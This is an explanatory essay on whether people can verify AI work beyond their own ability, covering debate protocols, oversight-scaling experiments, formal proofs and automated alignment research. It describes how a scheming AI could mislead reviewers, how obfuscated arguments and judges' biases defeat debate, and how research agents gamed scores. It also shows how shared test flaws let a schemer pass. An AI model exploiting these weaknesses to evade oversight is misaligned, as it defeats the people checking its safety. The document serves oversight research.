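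Schulman meant this scheme for a world in which people have kept their most powerful AI systems basically aligned but could still gradually give up control. The AI itself applies the rule that it must ask for approval of consequential actions. That might work well against a gradual handover, but it is much weaker against a scheming AI. Such an AI could decide that a harmful action wasn't consequential enough to mention, or it could ask for approval, teach the reviewer a misleading version of the background, and write a quiz that the reviewer would pass.

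## Can people verify the work of systems far more capable than they are?

Suppose the company stops all other work and gives its best reviewers as long as they like with the adviser's 300-page report. They could still fail to judge it if the adviser is much more capable than they are. But a gap in ability doesn't always prevent checking. People often confirm answers they could never have found themselves, and computer scientists have proved that a weak checker can sometimes test a much stronger party that it doesn't trust. How long people can keep verifying AI's work depends on how much critical work can be checked in these ways.

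### When checking is easier than producing

A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a couple of minutes by looking for repeated digits in its 27 rows, columns and boxes. The check works regardless of how capable or honest the solver was. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the general pattern. If the problem is to find values that satisfy a long list of conditions, an AI can provide the values along with its answer, and a person only has to confirm that they work.

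A completed sudoku is easy to verify because the staff can check the grid directly. If the adviser instead claims that a sudoku has no solution, the staff have no completed grid to inspect and may have to follow a long search through the possibilities. Many safety claims are likewise claims that something doesn't exist. The staff can confirm that a particular input makes a prototype misbehave by trying it, but they can't confirm that no input does by trying them all, because there are far too many.

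A mathematical proof can turn a claim about every possible case into a finite list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by rules that people accept. People can't check a long plan this way, because each step depends on how others react to the ones before it. If an AI adviser proposes 50 steps for getting rival companies to slow down, the only complete test is to carry out the plan. People may not agree on how to test a judgement, such as whether a risk is worth taking, even after they have acted on it.

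The adviser may also know more than the staff. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* suggests that an AI's advantage over people may come less from computing power than from having learned facts that people haven't. Suppose the adviser says, after millions of experiments, that a certain training method usually fails. To confirm this, the staff need the data and some reason to believe that the adviser didn't cherry-pick it, because they can't work out the answer by reasoning alone.

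### How a weak verifier can test a strong prover

An *interactive proof* is a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and decides whether to accept its claim. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend she doesn't trust claims that they are different colours. She holds them behind her back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls differ, the friend can always answer correctly. If they are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

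The friend's intelligence doesn't help him if the balls are identical. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim (*completeness*), and no prover, however capable, has more than a tiny chance of convincing her of a false one (*soundness*). But she has to follow a procedure that somebody has shown to be sound, and she has to keep the coin toss secret.

She also has to be precise about the claim, because the procedure shows only that the friend can tell the balls apart. If he has noticed a scratch on one of them, he will pass even if both balls are red. The company would have more trouble with the claim that the successor is safe, because nobody has stated it precisely, and nobody knows a set of questions that an AI could answer correctly only if the claim were true.

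### AI debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue about an answer, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. In the version that theorists mostly study, the debate goes like this:

1. One AI gives an answer and breaks the case for it into smaller claims.
2. The other AI picks a claim that it says is false.
3. The first AI breaks that claim into still smaller ones, and they carry on until they reach a claim that a person can easily judge.
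4. The person judges that claim alone, and the verdict settles the debate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that has written a large change to a piece of software. A second AI says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second objects to a single step, which uses a library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company runs. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

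If each round halves the argument, 20 rounds reduce about a million steps to one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) supports this with a theoretical result that a judge may need to inspect only a small part of the transcript. In theory, the judge can also be vastly weaker than the debaters. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the 2018 theorem as showing that debate with optimal play lets a judge with limited computing power settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if doing so would take an astronomically long time.

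The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the false claim. Real AI systems can't.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater could exploit this. The standard example is a debate about whether a huge number is prime. Suppose it is the product of two large primes. Both AIs know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the two factors, and no known method can find them in a practical amount of time.

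The dishonest AI claims that the number is prime. It splits the possible divisors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. The honest AI knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. It picks one, probably a true one, and the dishonest AI splits that range into ten smaller ones. Eventually the person judges a small claim that is true, and the honest AI loses.

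Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose naturally in earlier experiments. It could easily affect a debate about the adviser's report, because a critic AI might have good reason to think the conclusion was wrong but be unable to say which of several thousand experiments was misleading.

One fix is to make the first AI write out its whole argument in enough detail for a person to check. An honest debater can then win without an impossible search, but debate loses much of its advantage, which was that nobody had to write out the whole argument.

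### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the critic estimate probabilities instead of finding the flaw. An AI called Alice breaks her answer into a few subclaims, and the critic, an AI called Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims, raising the stakes each time, until a person judges the last one.

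In the example of the prime number, Bob can be certain that one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and still give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice can't find the false one either, she can only pick a subclaim at random to bet on. It is probably true, but Bob's estimate is then only ten percentage points too low, so she wins very little. Bob no longer loses the debate for admitting that he doesn't know where the flaw is.

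Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training on this game leads Alice to answer almost all questions correctly. The assumptions are demanding:

- An honest Alice must be able to answer all the subclaims in her argument.
- Her argument must be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't easily overturn the conclusion.
- People must judge the final small claims correctly.
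- Bob must have more computing power than Alice. In the proof, the amount he needs grows roughly eightfold with each subclaim that Alice adds to a step, so she can use only a few at a time.
- Training must actually find the strategies that the theorem describes.

The stability requirement rules out many ordinary arguments. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority verdict holds even if a tenth of all the studies are wrong. But if a conclusion needs all of 1,000 separate steps to be right, a 0.1% chance of error in each could overturn it. When an argument is unstable, Bob can win even if Alice is right. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since an honest Bob still beats false arguments. But if the only good arguments are unstable, the company might never get a usable answer about its successor.

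The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so a scheming adviser could answer 9,999 questions honestly, lie about the successor, and still have an excellent average. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this weakness with a protocol that works on each question. Bob can either win the debate by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument.

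Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of 99 papers support her, when no more than half do. She must have misdescribed at least a sixth of the papers, so if Bob randomly checks one of those she says support her, he has at least a 25% chance of catching her. If her argument goes five levels deep and the same odds apply at each level, his chance in a single debate is about one in 1,024. Repeating the debate about 5,000 times would give him a 99% chance of catching her at least once, whereas checking every claim at the bottom of the argument would take more than nine billion judgements.

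Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. A substantially better protocol would have to use something about how people judge. The theory depends on people getting its theorems right. An earlier version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors later found and fixed.

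Competition may also be the wrong format for some questions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves that a weak judge does better when two AI advisers try to resolve their disagreement together than when they debate, provided the advisers' confidence roughly matches how often they are right. This is a strong assumption to make about AIs that might be scheming.

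### What experiments have found

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models of varying ability play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead is expected to win about ten games out of eleven. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the first overseer were 400 points weaker in general ability than the final system being overseen. The calculation allows for a chain of overseers, in which each model vets a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer.

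| Game | What the overseen side tries to do | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Stay hidden among five other players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Mislead the judge | 51.7% (a coin toss gives 50%) |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The chances of successful oversight generally fell as the capability gap between the overseers and the AI grew. Even if oversight has a 90% chance of succeeding for each new generation of AI, the chance that it succeeds for seven generations in a row is only 48%.

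The percentages are rough because Engels and colleagues extrapolated them from straight lines fitted to the game results. They had also told the models to misbehave, and the hidden functions were simpler than real attacks. Some results were encouraging. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at writing hidden functions that worked, but no better at hiding the ones that worked. Still, these results don't show that weak overseers can reliably supervise much stronger systems.

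The debate experiments with human judges are more encouraging, though the effects are modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, read a debate between two copies of a capable AI model, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, there was no real change in accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

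Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and a judge who had read a debate was still wrong about two times in five. The best arrangement, which combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. That would be a useful improvement in a training signal, where many small judgements add up, but 65.3% accuracy is a poor basis for a single decision about the successor.

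A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading early framing. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may contain weaker tricks, but an AI trained for months to win debates might find much stronger ones.

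A debate can be unsafe even if it ends in a correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can influence how the judge interprets the evidence while the debate still reaches the right answer. For example, a reviewer might correctly conclude that a test was sound but be misled about what it meant for the successor.

The company could use AI judges instead of people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated particular people's backgrounds and beliefs were right about 78.5% of COVID-19 claims after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. But Carro and colleagues found that one AI judge improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while another fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could have been due to chance.

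Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model in each pair judging the stronger one's answers. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by about 14 to 16 percentage points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the judge checked much less once a critic had joined, and treated the criticism as an opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the finding fits the theory, which relies on a judge who can settle the last small claim.

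Debate can also make training more robust to *reward hacking*, in which an AI learns to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge soon began rewarding wrong answers and the model got worse. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed close to that peak. Accuracy reached 77.3% when training checked answers against the correct ones. But the researchers had to limit how much the critic could write, because in early runs without a limit it learned to write at great length and won almost every time.

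All these experiments used questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have scored the results. They show that debate can help a weak judge with some questions, particularly when the judge can check the point in dispute, but they can't show that it still helps when the debaters know far more than anyone who could score the result.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The checking program applies the same rules whether a student or a superintelligence wrote the proof, so people don't need to trust the prover. Experts can also examine the checker if it is small enough. A very capable AI might find a bug in the checker, so it makes sense to use more than one. But formal proof is the clearest case in which a gap in ability doesn't have to weaken verification.

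People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, which is called the *specification problem*. Suppose the company asks for a program that sorts a list of patients by age, with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that deletes every patient from the list would satisfy the request, and its proof would be valid, because an empty list is in order. The company should also have required the output to contain the same patients as the input.

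That mistake is easy to spot, but others aren't. Lean's main mathematics library, for example, defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formal statement can mean something slightly different from what a mathematician would expect. People can test a specification by proving simple consequences of it. If they can't prove that the sorted list is as long as the original, for instance, they have probably left something out. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers, software checks the submitted proofs, while the organisers promise to review new problem statements carefully.

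### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should be unusually well suited to human verification because its claims are precise and its rules of proof are accepted. Yet OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that ordinary written proofs of research-level problems are hard to verify without expert review. The company later published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Lean versions accompanied them.

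On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch.

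OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Fakti reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

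These 17 manuscripts, about 2.4% of the total, are only the ones in which somebody had already found a problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. A proof checker would catch a sign error that broke an argument if the formal version covered that argument.

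When a result has no formal proof, experts can't easily check it if they can't follow the written one. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. When the author asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". A reader who couldn't follow the proof couldn't tell which AI was right.

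A Lean proof can settle whether such a result is true even if nobody understands why. This may be enough for a mathematician who only wants to use the result, but as Mint notes, people still have to assess whether the result matters and whether its assumptions hold in their case. Some researchers try to provide an explanation with the formal proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that the company Axiom pairs its machine-checked proofs with human-readable versions.

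### Could proofs make AI safe?

Supporters of proof-based AI safety want to use proof checking on AI systems themselves. In the most ambitious version, developers write a mathematical model of the part of the world that an AI can affect, and precise rules for what the AI must not do. Before acting, the AI has to prove that its plan follows those rules in the model. People wouldn't need to know the AI's goals, because even a scheming AI can't prove a false theorem.

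Requiring formal proofs is attractive because more capable AI makes them easier to write. They used to take experts so long that few people wrote them. According to Mint, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and formalising and verifying it took only another 17 hours. If proofs become this quick to produce, the company could demand one for every important piece of software the adviser writes.

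The main objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical model, which may not match the real world. Engineers could prove that the software in an insulin pump never orders more than a safe dose, but someone would still have to confirm that the sensor reads correctly and the valve closes when it should. Engineers can test both of those. To prove that the successor will never manipulate its users, the company would need a formal definition of manipulation and an accurate mathematical model of people, and nobody has either. The adviser could offer to write them, but the staff would find that work hard to check too.

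Supporters can reply that partial proofs are still useful. For example, the company could prove that the software isolating the adviser never sends data out without permission. The proof would hold however clever the adviser was, as long as the hardware behaved as assumed. This would strengthen the company's precautions, but the staff would still have to decide whether to believe the adviser's report.

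### Which kinds of work people can still check

How well verification survives depends on what people have to judge for themselves at the end.

| Kind of work | What people have to judge | Outlook as AI becomes more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are their own evidence, such as a solved puzzle or an input that makes a prototype misbehave | Whether the answer meets the stated conditions | Checking can last |
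| Formal proofs and software with formal proofs | Whether the formal statement means what they intended | Checking can last if the statement stays simple enough to understand |
| Large programs, data analyses and ordinary written proofs | The particular points that AI critics dispute | Checking needs AI help, and may fail if the critics can't find the flaw or the argument is delicate |
| Long plans, claims about everything a system might do, and judgements of risk | The conclusion itself | No known method reliably preserves checking |

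The adviser's report might contain all of these. The staff could verify a theorem on page 40 with Lean, use AI critics to examine the data analysis on page 150, and still have no reliable way to check the recommendation on page 300. So the second premise of the argument for positive trust, that people eventually can't check critical work even with tools, is false for some critical work and plausible for the rest.

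The company can sometimes replace a question whose answer it can't check with one whose answer it can. Instead of asking whether the successor is safe, it could ask the adviser for inputs that make a prototype misbehave and try each one. Every input that worked would reveal a real flaw, even if the adviser was scheming. But if the adviser offered no inputs, the staff couldn't tell whether it had found none or was holding back.

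## Can alignment research be checked well enough to delegate it without trust?

The AI adviser's 300-page report on its successor is alignment research. If the staff could check that kind of research properly, the company could delegate it to the adviser without trusting the adviser. But people have good ways of judging only some alignment research.

### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it.

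The easiest kind to evaluate is what he calls "number go up", where people only have to check whether some measurement improved. Much of the research on making AI more capable is like this. For example, researchers can change how they train a model and measure whether it gets better at predicting text from the internet. Some alignment research also has a number to improve, such as how often a model is *sycophantic*, meaning it tells users what they want to hear.

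In normal science, people also have to ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Carlsmith counts physics, biology, and much of alignment research as normal science. He also includes mathematics, because people have reliable ways of checking it. One of his examples from alignment research is a study in which researchers trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned more generally. People can disagree about why this happened, but competing explanations often make different predictions, which further experiments can test.

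Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, because people can't test it or check it formally before they need to rely on it. They can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, speculation about the future and some political debates. In alignment, conceptual research includes working out how a future AI might deceive its developers, and combining many pieces of evidence into a case that a system is safe.

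Einstein's theory of relativity took brilliant thinking, but it was not conceptual research in this sense because people could test its predictions. Conceptual research can also become testable over time. For example, researchers can now test some of the early conceptual arguments about deceptive AI on real models.

The adviser's report probably contains all three kinds. It includes test scores and experiments, but its recommendation is conceptual, because the only direct way to test it is to build the successor and see what it does. Carlsmith thinks people have been fairly good at judging normal science but poor at judging conceptual research, where disagreements can last for centuries. Philosophers often agree about which work is good even when they disagree about the answers, but he still sees reason for pessimism.

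### Starting with experiments

Carlsmith wants AI to do a huge amount of experimental alignment research first. He thinks people can evaluate this work about as well as they evaluate biology or physics, and it has some advantages over both. Alignment researchers can run experiments at the speed of computers, and they can inspect and alter every part of a model, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

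People could then use this research to improve their ways of judging conceptual work. Carlsmith suggests several experiments:

- Keep some recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. See whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results, even though they can't judge string theory themselves.
- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether help from an AI lets those people find them.
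- Train an AI only on data up to a certain date, and test whether people can get accurate forecasts of later events from it.

When researchers plant mistakes in a piece of work, they already know the answer, so they can test whether an oversight method works before they rely on it. They still have to assume that a method that catches planted mistakes will also catch mistakes nobody planted.

The goal is an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he borrows from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. He expects it to be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, partly because people only have to judge research at the level of human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that building one won't take major conceptual advances, just as people could build an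 AI physicist without first doing a lot of new physics, though he accepts that he could be wrong about this.

Using an alignment MVP need not mean a handover, because people could still check its work. Carlsmith thinks that, in principle, people could do this even for AIs much better at research than any human. In practice, a company would have to weigh the extra safety from checking against falling behind its competitors.

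Carlsmith points out that an AI's work may be harder to judge than a colleague's work of the same quality, because people often have better evidence that the colleague is trying to do good research. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it isn't clear whose standards an "expert-level" AI would have to meet.

### Experiments that had a score to improve

The best results so far come from the easiest kind of research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, the agents had a small target model and three to five public tests that measured the failure.

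Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a description of it before seeing any results, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and receive a score. For each test, the score was:

*share of the gap closed = (new score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score)*

A method that raised a model's score on a test from 60% to 90% would close 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the results from the tests using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any result fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing one test and ignoring the others. They also disqualified methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

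According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's performance on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several tests seems to have mattered, because when agents worked on only one, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

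The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human proposals averaged 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while each agent figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably included some luck.

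In a further test that came close to Anthropic's own problem, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve its results on the same audit that produced the 65%, so the figure is weaker evidence than a score on a test it had never seen. The audit also covered only failures that people already knew how to look for.

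Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already reported in *A3* that an AI agent could reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. These were also failures that researchers could measure.

### When a better score means less than it seems

The weak-to-strong project also had a measurable target. Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small model to represent human supervisors and a larger one to represent an AI more capable than its supervisors. The small model labelled the training data, often wrongly, and the agents looked for ways to train the larger model well anyway.

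The 97% result was for judging which of two chat responses people would prefer. When the researchers moved the best method to new subjects, it recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics and made programming performance worse. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system, but the half-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. That test used only one method and a simple way of scoring, so other methods might still work at that scale.

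Some agents found ways to raise the score without making any progress on supervision. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the small model and told the larger one to choose that answer. Wen and colleagues had prepared a separate set of less familiar questions to test whether methods worked more widely, but methods that exploited patterns like this did well on those questions too. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, but they found and disqualified them. They also used the chat data for the main search because it was harder to game.

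People don't need to trust an agent to confirm that the method it proposed raises a score, because they can rerun the method on data the agent never saw. But they still have to decide whether the score measures what they care about. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research, in place of proposing and testing ideas.

### Research questions without a score

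*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two questions with no measurable target. Each was a central question from a different paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about how to detect when a table of data differs too much from what a model was built to handle.

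An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model usage and a separate computing budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with their computers and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents gave up on their best ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change in data, found that they failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Both left more than half of their model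 budget unspent.

AI reviewers caught many of the faults that the human graders found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents usually responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same weaknesses.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do much better.

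The graders could tell that the research was bad, which is fairly encouraging, but they had already spent months answering the same questions. A company whose own experts had to answer every question first would gain little by delegating the research. Both papers were also obviously poor, and a convincing paper with a serious mistake would be harder to judge. AI reviewers might help, but one of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts of these papers. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, but because both papers were bad, nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.

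### A misleading safety assessment without any scheming

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, is mainly about the kind of recommendation found on the last page of the adviser's report. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people align the next. The people and AIs together produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely the next system is to be safe, which here means that it isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the system and uses it to help assess the one after that. Over time, the AIs do more of the research and people do less.

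Bowkis and colleagues worry about an assessment that is convincing but wrong. Their argument assumes that the AIs doing the research are not scheming to sabotage it. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next system, since the developer would then at least know that it had failed.

Such an assessment involves several hard-to-check tasks. For example, someone who decides what an experiment on a small model means for a much more capable one could easily be wrong and have no good way to find out. Other tasks are easy to judge even though they lack a clear test of success. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down the rule they use.

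That decision is necessary because people have to measure alignment by proxy. A company can't safely give the successor a chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. It has to rely on proxies, such as how honestly the successor answers test questions or whether a technique works on weaker models, and then judge how much the results show about the successor's alignment. The agent that chose the most common answer in the weak-to-strong project scored well on a proxy without doing what the proxy was meant to measure.

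Human researchers misjudge evidence too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists who believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Physicists abandoned the idea after later experiments and Einstein's theory. Science can usually recover from such mistakes because people build on a wrong idea and eventually notice that it doesn't work. In alignment, a company may already have deployed a dangerous system by the time anyone notices.

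### Five tests that share a flaw

A second hard-to-check task is combining pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the company has trained the successor but not yet deployed it, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is scheming. The staff give it five tests. A system that isn't scheming always passes, and a schemer has a 20% chance of passing each test. The successor passes all five.

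If the tests are independent, the calculation is:

*chance that a schemer passes all five = 0.2⁵ = 0.032%*

*chance that the successor is scheming = (0.5 × 0.00032) ÷ (0.5 × 0.00032 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.03%*

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the five tests share a flaw that lets any system pass all of them. For example, they might all contain some detail that tells the successor it is in a test. Then:

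*chance that a schemer passes all five = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032 ≈ 10%*

*chance that the successor is scheming = (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%*

The risk is nearly 300 times higher than with independent tests, although the staff have seen the same results. Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps, because a schemer would pass them all whenever the flaw was present. Even if the successor passed 100 of them, the chance that it was scheming would still be about 9%.

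Using different kinds of test helps much more. Suppose the staff use one method for three of the tests and an unrelated method for the other two, and each method has its own 10% chance of a flaw. The chance that the successor is scheming after five passes is about 1.4%. But the staff have to know that the methods are unrelated. To reduce the risk to 0.1% with the original five tests, they would need to be confident that the chance of a shared flaw was below about 0.07%, and they can't learn that from the test results.

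Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of shared error. Copies of an AI have the same training, human reviewers have some of the same biases, and separate studies often use the same methods and assumptions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 agents proposed methods and a monitor using the same model read each one before it ran, so the monitor could have overlooked the same problems as the agents.

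The company could make the evidence easier to combine by asking the adviser to pick the few most important studies. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, people would then rely on the AI's judgement of which studies matter. The staff could check every study on the list and still be misled by what the adviser had left out.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI design a few new experiments that capture what a large body of research has found. A second AI would see only those experiments and try to predict the original research's conclusions. If it succeeded, people would have much less to read and fewer connections between studies to worry about, though the method would still depend on the original research being sound. Debate between AIs could help people judge individual claims, but Bowkis and colleagues don't think existing forms of debate handle related errors well enough.

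### Would people miss more mistakes in AI research?

Human safety assessments can contain all these errors, so the danger of delegating depends partly on whether AI makes them harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think that it might:

1. Training rewards AIs for work that people approve of. The mistakes that remain tend to be the ones that people don't notice.
2. AIs may make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an AI might call a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. Reviewers might not think to look for this.
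3. AI research may have more errors in common than human research, because the agents share their training and often their internal parameters.
4. AIs can produce far more research, so an assessment may rest on a larger body of evidence with more hidden connections.
5. The solutions for very advanced systems may rely on arguments that people can't follow at all.

These reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether reviewers miss more mistakes in AI research than in human research. They cite current models that write false proofs or exaggerate what they have done, though people can still catch many of these errors fairly easily. The reasons may apply at different times. Reviewers could learn to recognise some of the unfamiliar mistakes, and a company could ask for less research, but people still couldn't check an argument they couldn't follow, however careful they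 were.

Research done by AI can also be easier to check in some ways. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents recorded every failed attempt, whereas people usually publish only what worked. The researchers also spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. But this research had a measurable target and ideas that people could still understand, so it doesn't answer the worry about more advanced systems.

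An experiment could help show whether experts catch mistakes in AI papers as often as in human ones. Researchers could put mistakes of similar importance into both kinds of paper, have the same experts review them, and compare how many the experts found in each. The researchers would also have to include mistakes that AIs had made naturally, because people might not be able to invent convincing examples of errors that people don't make.

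### Does capabilities research have better feedback?

Some people object to relying on AI for alignment research because it lacks the objective feedback that capabilities research has. AI might therefore speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues similarly point out that researchers can usually measure a new model's capabilities soon after training it, but can't directly measure whether it would misbehave when it had the chance to do serious harm.

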